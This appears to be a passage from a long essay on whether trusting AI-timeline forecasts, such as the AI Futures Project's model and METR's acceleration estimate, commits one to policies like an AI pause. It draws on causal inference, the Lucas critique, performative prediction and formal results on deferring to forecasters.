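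The example refutes the assumption that nearly correct equations must give nearly correct probabilities. But Winsberg and Goodwin are right that it doesn't show that such equations give badly wrong ones. The practical disagreement is also narrower than it looks, since Winsberg himself rejects short-term local projections, though his reason is what modellers know about rainfall rather than a general theorem about chaos.

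### How the AI Futures Model gets from coding tasks to a date

Forecasting when AI will fully automate AI research is a climate-like task under Thompson and Smith's distinction, because such automation has never happened. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that the AI Futures Project used for this forecast in December 2025. It starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR gives AI systems coding tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds a given share of the time. The forecasters use the horizon for an 80% success rate, extend its trend, and guess how long it would have to be for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff.

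They then adjust the trend for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's own help with research, which would bring it forward. The next stage after coding is "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model estimates how quickly AI improves at this until it equals the best human researcher and people are no longer needed. Repeating the whole calculation many times with different inputs produces a probability distribution over dates.

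Of these links, METR has measured only the time horizons, on tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to grade the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote that he did not know whether full automation would require a time horizon of one month or one hundred years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every four months, this uncertainty alone amounts to nearly three and a half years.

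The shape of the curve matters even more. Kokotajlo's preferred version, in which the doublings get faster, put the Automated Coder in 2029, while a steady exponential put it in 2034. The research-taste stage has no comparable trend to extend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of the inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

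The guesses can change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one year because a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his revised doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. He and Lifland also had better reasons for revising, including new METR measurements that showed faster growth.

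In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues switched to coding uplift as their preferred starting point. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

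This removes much of the guesswork about the endpoint, but the starting value is hard to estimate. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030. The doubling time also comes partly from employee surveys, which Kokotajlo adjusted towards the opinions of researchers he respects.

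Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates. It is some reassurance about the first stage. But the three methods only set how much progress an Automated Coder requires, and they feed into the same model, so they would share any error in the rest of it. Two people using that model can also reach quite different dates:

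| Forecast issued | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 or 2030 | 2032 |
| Early 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland also differ in their uncertainty. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance of arrival by October 2070. If one of these forecasts proved accurate or inaccurate, that would therefore be evidence about the forecaster's inputs as much as about the model's equations.

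### The quarrel over the 2025 model

The AI Futures Project had published an earlier timeline model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal wrote that people in physics want a model to have strong conceptual support or a good fit to existing data before they base decisions on it, and that this model had neither.

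titotal criticized the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, which adds up to 45. After 45 months the horizon is infinite, however short it was at the start, and has passed any threshold the forecaster chose for full automation, so the choice of curve largely fixes the date in advance. titotal also objected that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards, and that many other curves fit the few data points equally well.

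*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit and that the case for the faster curve had been underdeveloped, but it defends the curve. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, the trend must eventually run faster than an exponential. This is a good argument that growth speeds up at some point, but it doesn't support the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting in 2025, and the forecast date depends on that figure.

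They also conceded that a bug had made the program miscalculate how much AI would speed up research on the way to full automation. Fixing it made the median nine months later. Together, the corrections from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and the forecasters themselves moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The new model of December 2025 moved the date later still, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of that shift to changes in the modelling than to new evidence about AI.

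They defend using such a model on the grounds that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school needs some view of whether AI will upend the profession before the degree pays off, and refusing to give a number usually means assuming that it won't. They think an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable case for publishing the model and giving it some weight. It doesn't answer titotal's objection to relying on the exact dates, but the two sides are fairly close on that point, since both recommend plans that hold up even if the expected timing is badly wrong.

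By late 2026 the forecasters were back to expecting a superhuman AI researcher, an even more demanding milestone, in 2027. If one arrives then, the buggy model of April 2025 will have been closer than its corrected replacements. That would support the forecasters' general sense that progress would be fast, but hardly the calculation, because correcting its mistakes made the predicted date less accurate.

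### METR's estimate and the revision of November 2026

The return to 2027 came largely from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that the pace had doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, but would not have been surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3.

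The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. From October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

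METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but AI's share is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. Employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if these employees were 12 times as productive, they would not make 12 times the progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also cautioned that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to messier work.

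Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's admission that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. METR's estimate is therefore decent evidence that one company recently sped up on well-specified tasks, but its view of the coming year is much less certain.

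Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In response, they ran several simple extrapolations that bypass most of the model, using trends in research taste, in employees' reported uplift and in how many research tasks Anthropic had automated. Most of these put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the one based on reported uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept the old model and inputs but discarded every simulated history that did not match METR's figure. The median date among the remaining histories was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because recent growth then looked less steep.

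Discarding the runs that fail is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the model's structure is right, but a surprise this large puts the structure in doubt. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the structure, which gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and thinks a better model would have given it 30%. Their confidence in the structure should fall to (0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.30), or about 35%. The 80% and 30% are illustrative, while the 4% is a real figure and an upper limit. The surviving runs match November 2026, but possibly for the wrong reasons. If so, the match is poor evidence about 2027. Lifland and colleagues changed both inputs and structure to look for what had gone wrong, and reached no firm conclusion.

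The simple extrapolations avoid some of that problem, since a trend in employees' reports doesn't depend on the old equations. But several of them rely on the same company's recent data, so they aren't fully independent of each other. On balance, the new evidence justified moving the forecast earlier, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecasters now have a model that works. They used the new date to call for a pause within days of learning that the old forecast had failed.

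### Whether past underestimates support a new forecast

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the company, seemed to take a different view by late November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

This does not contradict METR's estimate, which came from studying another company. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, or its index may exaggerate the change. But it is evidence against extending METR's estimate to the whole industry, and it shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving any faster. Forecasts of faster AI progress based on coding automation assume that automating coding speeds up progress, which had apparently not happened at Google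 DeepMind as of October.

Benjamin Todd makes the best case for trusting the more aggressive forecasters. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

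If superforecasters have repeatedly expected too little progress, their next estimate of a benchmark score is probably too low as well. Their record justifies raising that estimate and similar ones, unless they have already corrected for the error. It is also evidence against dismissing short timelines simply because technology forecasts tend to be hype.

The track record is much weaker support for a particular date for full automation. The forecasts that Todd scored concern things that people could check within 18 months. They are also far from independent. If progress in 2026 was faster than nearly everyone expected, hundreds of forecasts would be wrong for the same reason, and someone who always predicts rapid progress would score very well, even though the same reasoning would have scored badly in a slow period.

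The AI Futures Project's forecasts have not erred consistently in one direction. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was too fast. Early in 2026 the project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it put the figure at 70–90%. Its December 2025 forecast, made with a replacement model, was too slow. A standard correction for underestimating progress would have improved the December forecast but made the April scenario less accurate.

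Forecasters can build a more relevant record by predicting steps that come before the final milestone. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027. If careful measurements matched both figures, they would support the trend his forecast extends, though not yet the later step from coding to research taste. Those measurements would have to be far better than the ones he started from, which ranged from 1.04 to 4.

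## From what will happen to what a policy would change

Even if careful measurements vindicated the AI forecasters and everyone came to trust their dates, the argument for a pause would still need its second premise, that the model's outputs cover what each available policy would cause. People can know accurately what will happen and still know little about what would happen if somebody intervened.

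### Observing a condition and bringing it about

Imagine 1,000 coastal towns, half on exposed shores and half on sheltered ones. Councils in exposed towns are much more likely to have built a sea wall. Over ten years the floods come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Towns with a wall | Towns without a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 180 of 450 flood (40%) | 30 of 50 flood (60%) |
| Sheltered | 2 of 50 flood (4%) | 45 of 450 flood (10%) |
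| All towns | 182 of 500 flood (36.4%) | 75 of 500 flood (15%) |

Walls reduce flooding on both kinds of shore. But a forecaster who knows only whether a town has a wall gives a 36.4% chance of flooding for towns with one and 15% for the rest. These forecasts will be perfectly calibrated if the next decade resembles the last. A minister who mistook them for the effects of building walls would conclude that walls more than double the risk, and might order councils to tear them down.

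Statisticians write the forecaster's figure as P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to hold. The minister needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To calculate it, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, one replaces whatever normally determines X with the chosen value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Here that means giving a wall to every town, or to none, without changing which towns are exposed:

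P(flood | do(wall)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%

P(flood | do(no wall)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Building walls everywhere would therefore leave the risk 13 points lower than having none, so the calibrated forecasts put the two policies in the wrong order. The forecaster's 36.4% is also an average of 40% and 4%, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because nine in ten towns with walls are exposed. Exposure causes both walls and floods, which makes it what statisticians call a confounder. The calculation works only if there are no other confounders. If richer towns build walls and also dig better drains, the minister has to allow for wealth too, and the table doesn't show whether they do.

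The two probabilities can differ greatly. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a hidden factor with probability *p* produces both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Observing X then makes Y certain, while setting X leaves the probability of Y at *p*. For example, if a rare engine fault always lights a warning lamp and always stops the engine, the lamp predicts the stoppage perfectly, but wiring it to stay on won't stop a healthy engine. In ordinary policy choices, the p(s | a) in the expected-utility formula therefore has to mean p(s | do(a)).

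### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only the forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast someone deciding whether to take an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Let X be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff. The benefit of doing slightly more of X is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on how much it will rain, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second is the benefit from changing the rain. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so its second term is zero. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

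Their real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues used insurance claims from before the surgery to predict who would die between one and twelve months after it. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. The change also postponed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

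This is a prediction problem only because doctors already knew what a new joint does for a patient. Kleinberg and colleagues also had to check that the riskiest patients didn't gain the most from surgery, and they found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary much with risk. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. So even this decision relies on causal knowledge, though nobody disputes that knowledge.

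The same forecast can inform decisions that adapt to an outcome and decisions that try to change it. A town that expects the sea to rise can build a higher sea wall without changing the climate, whereas a carbon tax is meant to change it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to go to law school can use an AI timeline as a plain prediction, but a government considering a pause in AI development is trying to change the predicted date. Trusting the forecast therefore brings the student much closer to a decision than it brings the government.

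### The Lucas critique

A sea wall holds back water the same way no matter who ordered it. Effects that depend on people's plans are less reliable, because people change their plans when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to the large statistical models economists used both to forecast the economy and to simulate policies. He praised the models' forecasts, but argued that what made the models good at short-term forecasting had no bearing on whether they could evaluate a policy.

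His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Many economists inferred that a government could have permanently higher output by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see their own price rise but can't tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more when prices beat their expectations:

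output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people have long expected 2% inflation. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician will find a dependable trade-off. The government then aims for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, inflation no longer exceeds expectations and output is back on trend. The relationship in the data was real, and it broke down because the government tried to exploit it. In Lucas's model, b itself also shrinks when the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

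Good forecasting can hide this problem. Lucas observed that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to match their latest errors. This was sensible and improved the next forecast, but it didn't require knowing why the relationships in the equations were changing. Similarly, if AI forecasters refit their model to a surprising new measurement, their next predicted date may well be more accurate, but the refitting doesn't show how companies would behave under a pause.

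Responses also depend on how long people expect a policy to last. Lucas estimated that an investment tax credit that firms expect to last about a year could stimulate investment roughly 4.5 times as much as one they expect to be permanent. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower this figure somewhat.

Lucas thought that when a government announces a lasting rule and people understand it, economists have some hope of predicting the response from how behaviour varied under earlier rules. They have far less hope with improvised measures. Grossman notes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that even this strategy proved vulnerable to Lucas's own logic, because people who form sensible expectations about policy will also have expectations about whether the rule itself will change. Grossman therefore separates counterfactuals, which describe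 what would happen if a government did something, from forecasts, which have to include a guess at what it will do.

Keynesian economists reasonably questioned whether such changes in behaviour explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. The Lucas critique shows that a relationship can shift when policy does, but only evidence about the particular case can establish how much.

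### Emissions paths and trend lines

Isaac (2013), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice*, imagines two models of how cane toads, an invasive species, will spread across Australia. A statistician's model extends the trend of past toad movements and reproduces the spread since 1935 very well. A biologist's model is built from the toads' biology, including how far they leap and how long they are active each day, but it fits the past spread badly. Isaac holds that scientists have no agreed way of ranking a good fit to past data against a basis in biology. That seems right for predicting whether the toads will reach Perth if left alone. But if a government wants to know whether a fence would stop them, only the biologist's model includes anything a fence would affect.

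Climate forecasts differ in a similar way. Extending the past warming trend of 0.2°C a decade in a straight line to 2060 gives the same temperature whether emissions double or stop, because the calculation doesn't include emissions. A physical climate model takes the emissions path as an input, so modellers can compare two paths by setting the emissions to each in turn and running the model. This amounts to carrying out the do-operation on a computer. Modellers have good reason to apply the result to the real planet, because carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of why it was emitted or what people expected the government to do.

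A model's past record gives limited support for claims about what a policy would change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a model tuned to a world with Arctic sea ice may perform poorly once the ice has gone. Confidence that warming will continue usually rests more on the physics of the greenhouse effect, which the models agree with, than on the models' output alone. That physics lets scientists say something about emissions paths nobody has tried.

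Even so, a climate model covers only the step from emissions to warming, and governments influence emissions indirectly, through taxes, subsidies and rules. A carbon tax might lead a steel firm to cut its emissions, move abroad, or wait for the next government to repeal the tax. Lucas's objection applies fully to this earlier step, from policy to emissions. Someone who trusts the climate model has strong grounds for believing that lower emissions mean less warming, but weaker grounds for believing that a particular tax will lower emissions by a particular amount.

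### What a timeline forecast leaves out about a pause

Like most AI timelines, the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it describes what would happen without the pause they call for. Judging the pause requires a description of what would happen if it were adopted.

Their main timeline model includes growth in computing power and research staff, so a user can reduce either and calculate a later date. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste that they ran in November has no variable for either. But the fuller model has the same limitation as a climate model. It can calculate a date from a given amount of computing power, but not how much computing power companies and governments would use after a pause was announced.

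Suppose all American companies stop for two years, but a foreign rival nine months behind them keeps going. The first superhuman AI researcher arrives nine months late instead of two years late, and the rival owns it. Or suppose everyone stops training new models but continues to buy chips and work out better methods on paper. They could make up much of the lost time as soon as the pause ended. If companies learn of the pause six months ahead, they also have a reason to rush their work before it starts. In all of these cases, the forecast of what happens without a pause could be exactly right.

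A delay also has to make people safer. Ruth and Tomas assumed that ten years of safety research would halve the risk of extinction, but no timeline forecast includes such an estimate. Without one, Ruth could accept the 2027 date and still not know whether a pause would save anyone. A supporter of the pause can reply that an early date makes the present danger great enough to justify trying even a doubtful remedy. This may be right, but it depends on how likely a pause is to help and what harm it might do.

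Asking forecasters about a pause can go wrong in the same way as in the sea wall example. Suppose they give a higher probability of catastrophe for futures in which governments pause than for futures in which they don't. They could be right even if pausing doesn't increase the risk, because governments are more likely to pause after an alarming incident, and such incidents are more common when AI is dangerous. A better question is what would happen if governments paused now, on the evidence they already have.

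### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast is also an action with effects. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a predictive model as an intervention, in Pearl's sense. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service whose forecast of a clear road defeats itself by attracting drivers and causing congestion. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, and therefore displays it prominently, may fulfil its own prediction.

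In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such effects that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded by showing that a forecast can still be correct after it is published. Let R(p) be the true probability of an event once someone has published the forecast p. If R has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast satisfies R(p) = p and so remains correct after publication. This is because the graph of R is a continuous line from the left side of a square to the right side, and such a line has to meet the diagonal, where R(p) = p.

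Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has an 80% chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and governments respond to a published forecast p by lowering that chance to R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing 80% lowers the chance to 32%, so the forecast will look badly wrong. Publishing 50% lowers it to 50%, so that forecast is accurate. A government deciding whether to act needs the 80% figure, because it is the chance if no government acts. The prospective law student needs the 50% figure, because it accounts for how governments respond.

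Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when people's response to a forecast jumps. The forecasters may have to randomise and must learn from many outcomes, so the result is little help with an event that can happen only once.

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, announcing any probability up to 50% makes the true probability one percentage point higher than announced, and announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower, so no announcement is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be almost perfectly calibrated, but the outcome is still a coin toss, with an average squared error of 0.25. Announcing 0% would make the true probability 1%, and announcing 100% would make it 99%. Either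 would cut the error to 0.01, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to choose 0% over 100%, even if the event is a war.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to accuracy steering, as opposed to learning. They warn that a model can be the best available on the data produced by its own use, even though a different model would have led to better results. No one could tell this from the data collected afterwards, a situation they compare to an echo chamber.

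In medicine, the harm could be serious. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the dying cancer patients with the best predicted survival, to spare the others its side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, while 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive either way. When the hospital stops treating the first group, the gap in survival widens from 30 points to 50. The model now separates the two groups more clearly than before, because the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit from it.

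Checking calibration would expose this, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But a model is also miscalibrated when acting on its forecasts prevents the outcome it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict an illness to prevent it. If they treat everyone at high risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, fewer heart attacks occur than the model predicted.

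Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and they conclude that it is useless for decisions. That conclusion holds only if changing the predicted outcome is the only benefit that counts, which is not true in cases like joint replacement. If withholding surgery from the riskiest patients leaves their chance of dying in the following year unchanged, the predictions stay calibrated, but those patients avoid a painful and pointless operation.

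Simply comparing a forecast with what happened is therefore a poor test of reliability when the forecast is meant to prompt action. A better test is to rerun the model with what people actually did, as Hausfather and colleagues did when they corrected old climate projections for actual emissions. If governments imposed a pause, AI forecasters could enter the computing power that companies used and see whether their model reproduced the progress that followed. This would also keep them from assuming that their warning had prevented every disaster that didn't happen.

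### When a model is reliable under intervention

People who think that trusting a model commits one to its policy conclusions can accept all this and ask for trust in a model that gives the right P(Y | do(X)) for every available policy. Such a model covers what each policy would cause, so its user needs to add much less to reach a decision. Someone who accepts that building walls everywhere would cut flooding from 35% to 22%, and agrees that this is worth the cost, can't defend demolishing walls on the grounds that towns with walls flood more often.

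Knowing the effect of a policy can matter more than knowing the future without it. Isaac recounts a line of work in economics that starts from the equation

y = aP + u

where P is the size of the policy, a is its effect per unit, and u is where the outcome would be without it. The government wants to minimise the expected squared distance between y and a target, y*. If it knows a exactly, the best P depends only on the average value of u, and doubt about the forecast makes no difference. In 1967 William Brainard worked out what happens when a is uncertain too. If a has mean ā and standard deviation σ, and is independent of u, the best policy is

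P = ā(y* − ū) / (ā² + σ²)

where ū is the average of u. Suppose the outcome is heading for 4 units below target and each unit of policy raises it by 1 on average. With a known effect, the government should choose P = 4. If the standard deviation of the effect is 1, it should choose P = 2. Someone can therefore trust the baseline forecast completely and still reasonably want half the policy. The result depends on the squared distance and on a policy that comes in any size, so it doesn't carry over directly to a choice between a full pause and none.

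Such a model is hard to get. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains that economists look for policy-invariant relationships, which stay the same when policy changes, so that they can predict the effects of untried policies. Data alone can't identify these relationships, because several causal models usually fit the same data. For example, researchers can't work out how buyers and sellers each respond to price from records of prices and quantities sold alone. They have to add assumptions, although they can sometimes put limits on an effect with fewer assumptions.

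Heckman judged the record of these ambitious models mixed at best, with few relationships proving stable. Other economists turned to natural experiments, in which circumstances vary a policy almost at random. These produced more credible estimates, but mainly of the effects of policies that already existed. Nobody has yet observed an industry-wide AI pause. In climate policy, the long step from emissions to temperature at least follows physical laws, whatever the policy is. Nearly every step from an AI pause to a safer outcome depends on what companies, governments and researchers would decide.

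## How trust in a model's probabilities binds a decision

Suppose a model covers what each available policy would cause. The argument's third premise is that the model's probabilities are the ones to act on, and the case for commitment is strongest here. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved that people who trust a forecaster in certain precisely defined senses should, by their own standards, let the forecaster's probabilities guide their decisions.

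### Belief as readiness to act

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey measured how strongly people believe something by how far they are prepared to act on it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is right and then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. Suppose the wrong road would add an hour to his journey, and he would accept a detour of up to 15 minutes. Asking saves him, on average, 60 minutes times the chance that he is wrong. At his 15-minute limit, the detour takes as much time as it saves, so he must put that chance at 15/60, which makes him 75% confident in his road.

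On this view, people who never act on a belief they profess don't really hold it. Zvi Mowshowitz expressed this complaint about belief in short AI timelines in a November 2026 newsletter: "If you fully believed that, you would act differently."

Retirement saving is a natural test of whether trusting a probability binds a decision. Nate Soares, coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has paid nothing into his retirement account in that time. But others with similar fears do the reverse, according to *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives AI a 99.9% chance of wiping out humanity within a hundred years unless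 humanity changes course, and he saves as much as he can. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, saves more than he used to because he fears that AI will make it hard to earn a living. Elon Musk's advice matches Soares's practice, but for nearly the opposite reason. He tells people not to worry about saving because he expects AI to bring abundance.

What people do depends on their desires and options as well as their beliefs. If the wrong road would delay Ramsey's traveller by only half an hour, the same 15-minute detour would mean that he was 50% confident. Or suppose $100 saved today will be worth $300 at retirement, after inflation. If a dollar is as useful then as now, saving makes sense when the chance of living to spend it is above one in three. For someone who would otherwise be poor in old age, a dollar might be five times as useful then, and the threshold drops to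 one in 15. At a 20% chance of survival, the first person should stop saving and the second should carry on.

Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One replied that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%. Yampolskiy's stated reason is similar. He sees a 0.1% chance of survival and would rather not be poor if it happens. Taken literally, that is a weak reason, since 0.1% is far below one in 15. But his estimate covers a century, so he may still think he has a good chance of reaching retirement. More generally, thezvi advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

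What a probability implies for a decision also depends on the options available. When Anthropic's shares began trading, investors bid them up to 17% above the offer price, although the technology's creators had warned that it could end humanity. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls this both perverse and sensible. If the fears are overblown, the investors profit, and if the fears are right, the money won't matter. This reasoning works for small investors because, unlike governments, they can't affect the outcome, though they could also spend the money now instead of investing it.

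The complaint still has force against people whose professed belief makes no difference to anything they do. A cleaner test holds the payoffs fixed. Offer someone a choice between $100 if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and $100 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who puts the arrival above 50% and expects money to be equally useful in both cases should choose the first. (A bet on extinction would test nothing, since nobody could collect.)

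### Total trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact link between belief and action. It examines what it takes for one person to defer to another's probabilities. The obvious answer is a principle called Reflection, under which a person who learns that an expert gives some event a probability of 70% adopts 70% as well, and does the same for all the expert's opinions.

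Reflection fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose a forecaster is only 70% sure that her probabilities are the best available. A minister who supposes that they are the best is then certain of something she doubts, so he can't match all her opinions. One popular repair, adopting the opinions she would have if she learned that hers were the best, is too permissive. Suppose either A or B is true, and the expert gives whichever is true a probability of only 20%. Someone who starts at 50% for each can satisfy the repaired principle, even though the expert would lose every even-odds bet on which is true.

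Dorst and colleagues propose a different condition, total trust. Write E(X) for the minister's expectation of some quantity X, and F(X) for the forecaster's estimate of it, whatever that turns out to be. The minister totally trusts the forecaster if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | F(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

For example, if he learns only that she expects at least £50 million of flood damage, he must expect at least £50 million too. Applying the condition to −X gives the matching rule for low estimates, so if he learns only that she expects at most £50 million, he must also expect at most £50 million.

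Total trust is provably equivalent to preferring the forecaster's probabilities to one's own in every decision problem. If a minister totally trusts a forecaster, then before hearing her probabilities he expects to do at least as well by choosing whichever option is best according to them as by picking any option himself.

One direction of the proof starts by supposing that total trust fails, so that if the minister learned that her estimate of X was at least 50, he would expect X to be worth only 45. If the choice is between X and a fixed payment just below 50, her probabilities favour X whenever her estimate is at least 50, but he would expect the fixed payment to be worth more. He would therefore rather always take the fixed payment than let her decide.

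For the other direction, suppose there are two policies, A and B, and let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The forecaster's probabilities favour A when her estimate of X is at least zero. By total trust, the minister then also expects A to do at least as well as B. He therefore expects no loss from letting her replace B with A in those cases, so delegating is at least as good as always choosing B. Swapping the policies shows that delegating is also at least as good as always choosing A.

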